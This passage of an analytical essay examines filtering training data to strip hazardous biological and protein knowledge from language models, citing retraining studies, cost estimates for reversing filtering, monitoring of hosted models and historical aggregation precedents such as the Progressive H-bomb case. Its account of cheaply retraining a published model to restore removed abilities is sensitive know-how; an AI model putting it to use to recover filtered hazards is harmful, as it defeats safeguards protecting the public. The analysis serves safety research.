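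Their retraining results are less favourable to document filtering than those of O'Brien and colleagues. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The two studies used different unlearning methods, subjects and measures of recovery, so these figures don't directly contradict the earlier tenfold advantage, but they suggest that it depends heavily on how the developer filters.

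Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering also had a greater effect on larger protein models and cost more to reverse in them. Even so, restoring the performance of their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, took less than $80 of computing. They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

How hard the removed data are to get matters more than the price of computing. O'Brien and colleagues say the harmless questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect that collecting good material on a real hazard would take considerable money and expertise. Most of the relevant protein sequences, by contrast, are already public. Filtering therefore gives much less protection when the removed data are easy to get in bulk.

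Labelling errors are another weakness. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers unwanted knowledge into a chosen part of the network, which the developer can then delete. Unwanted text that the labels missed still mainly affected that part. When the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping everything else. In database terms, it can catch some of the supporting facts that nobody listed.

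*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering training data effective against some unwanted abilities, but warns that it is costly and makes mistakes, that internet text comes in many languages, and that harm is hard to judge out of context. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from its training text, but postponed detection tailored to specific harms until future training runs.

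### Security as delay and expense

The pessimistic argument shows that someone can still obtain the removed ability, not that removal is useless. A safe that a burglar could eventually open is still worth buying if it keeps him busy until the police arrive. Database researchers also accepted protection that only made attacks harder, by requiring either more computation, as for Lipton and Wong, or a large number of queries, as in Denning's random sampling.

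As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people would misuse an ability if they could get it from a model in an evening, but only 20 would persist if removing it from the model meant they needed six months and $50,000. The removal would stop 98% of them, although all 1,000 could still have succeeded in principle. A test that checks only whether the ability is recoverable would count the removal as a failure.

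The benefit depends on who the remaining 20 people are. They may include the most capable and determined, and for a weapon that could kill thousands, one success would be too many. If someone retrains a published model and shares the result, everyone else can skip the six months of work. The database equivalent is a user who runs a long series of queries and then posts the answer. The work can also get easier over time, as computing gets cheaper and better models need fewer clues.

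A developer that keeps the model on its own servers is in a stronger position because outsiders can't freely change the parameters. They mostly have to supply the missing knowledge in prompts, where the developer may notice it, especially if it checks whole conversations. If the model is published, filtering has to work without this monitoring.

The cost-raising reply seems to me O'Brien and colleagues' best defence, but the evidence for it is still indirect.

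The studies measure exam scores, prediction errors and computing costs, but not how much longer a real project would take. Maiwald and colleagues say nobody yet has a way to convert their scores into estimates of biological risk.

### Secrets compiled from open information

Governments have long faced the possibility that harmless facts become dangerous in combination, which is known in multilevel databases as the aggregation problem. Executive Order 13526, which set US classification rules in 2009, let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if the items together revealed an additional association or relationship that met the usual standard for secrecy and that the individual items did not already reveal. This was more demanding than a rule that makes any list of more than five records secret, because officials had to identify what the combination added.

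The order applied only to information that the government owned, produced or controlled, and it barred officials from classifying basic scientific research with no clear connection to national security. It therefore protected compilations without trying to withdraw ordinary science. A developer hopes to do roughly the same by filtering out specialist documents and keeping textbooks.

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment it exists, unless the U.S. government declassifies it. In 1979 the government used the act against the magazine *The Progressive*, which planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that it could restrict even public information if someone had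 combined it into something dangerous.

In March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily prohibited publication. He concluded that the article contained important concepts that he could not find in the public record. He didn't think it would enable anyone to build a bomb at home, but he feared that it could help a medium-sized country move faster and avoid dead ends. He was therefore trying to keep the discovery slow and difficult rather than make it impossible.

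The information didn't stay secret for long. A researcher found sensitive weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because the government had declassified them by mistake. In September, a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, so no appeal court ruled on its argument, and *The Progressive* published the article. The lawsuit had also drawn attention to Morland's work and suggested that he was close to the truth, much as a refusal to answer can confirm a guess.

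The precedent supports treating a compilation as more sensitive than its parts, but it also shows that restricting the compilation offers weak protection when other people can assemble the same parts. Morland took months to assemble them. A capable language model could do this much faster, so a rule that relies on compiling being slow and difficult may protect less than it did in 1979.

Filtering also creates a compilation. The documents a filter removes may all be public, but together they are the material someone would need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept that collection private.
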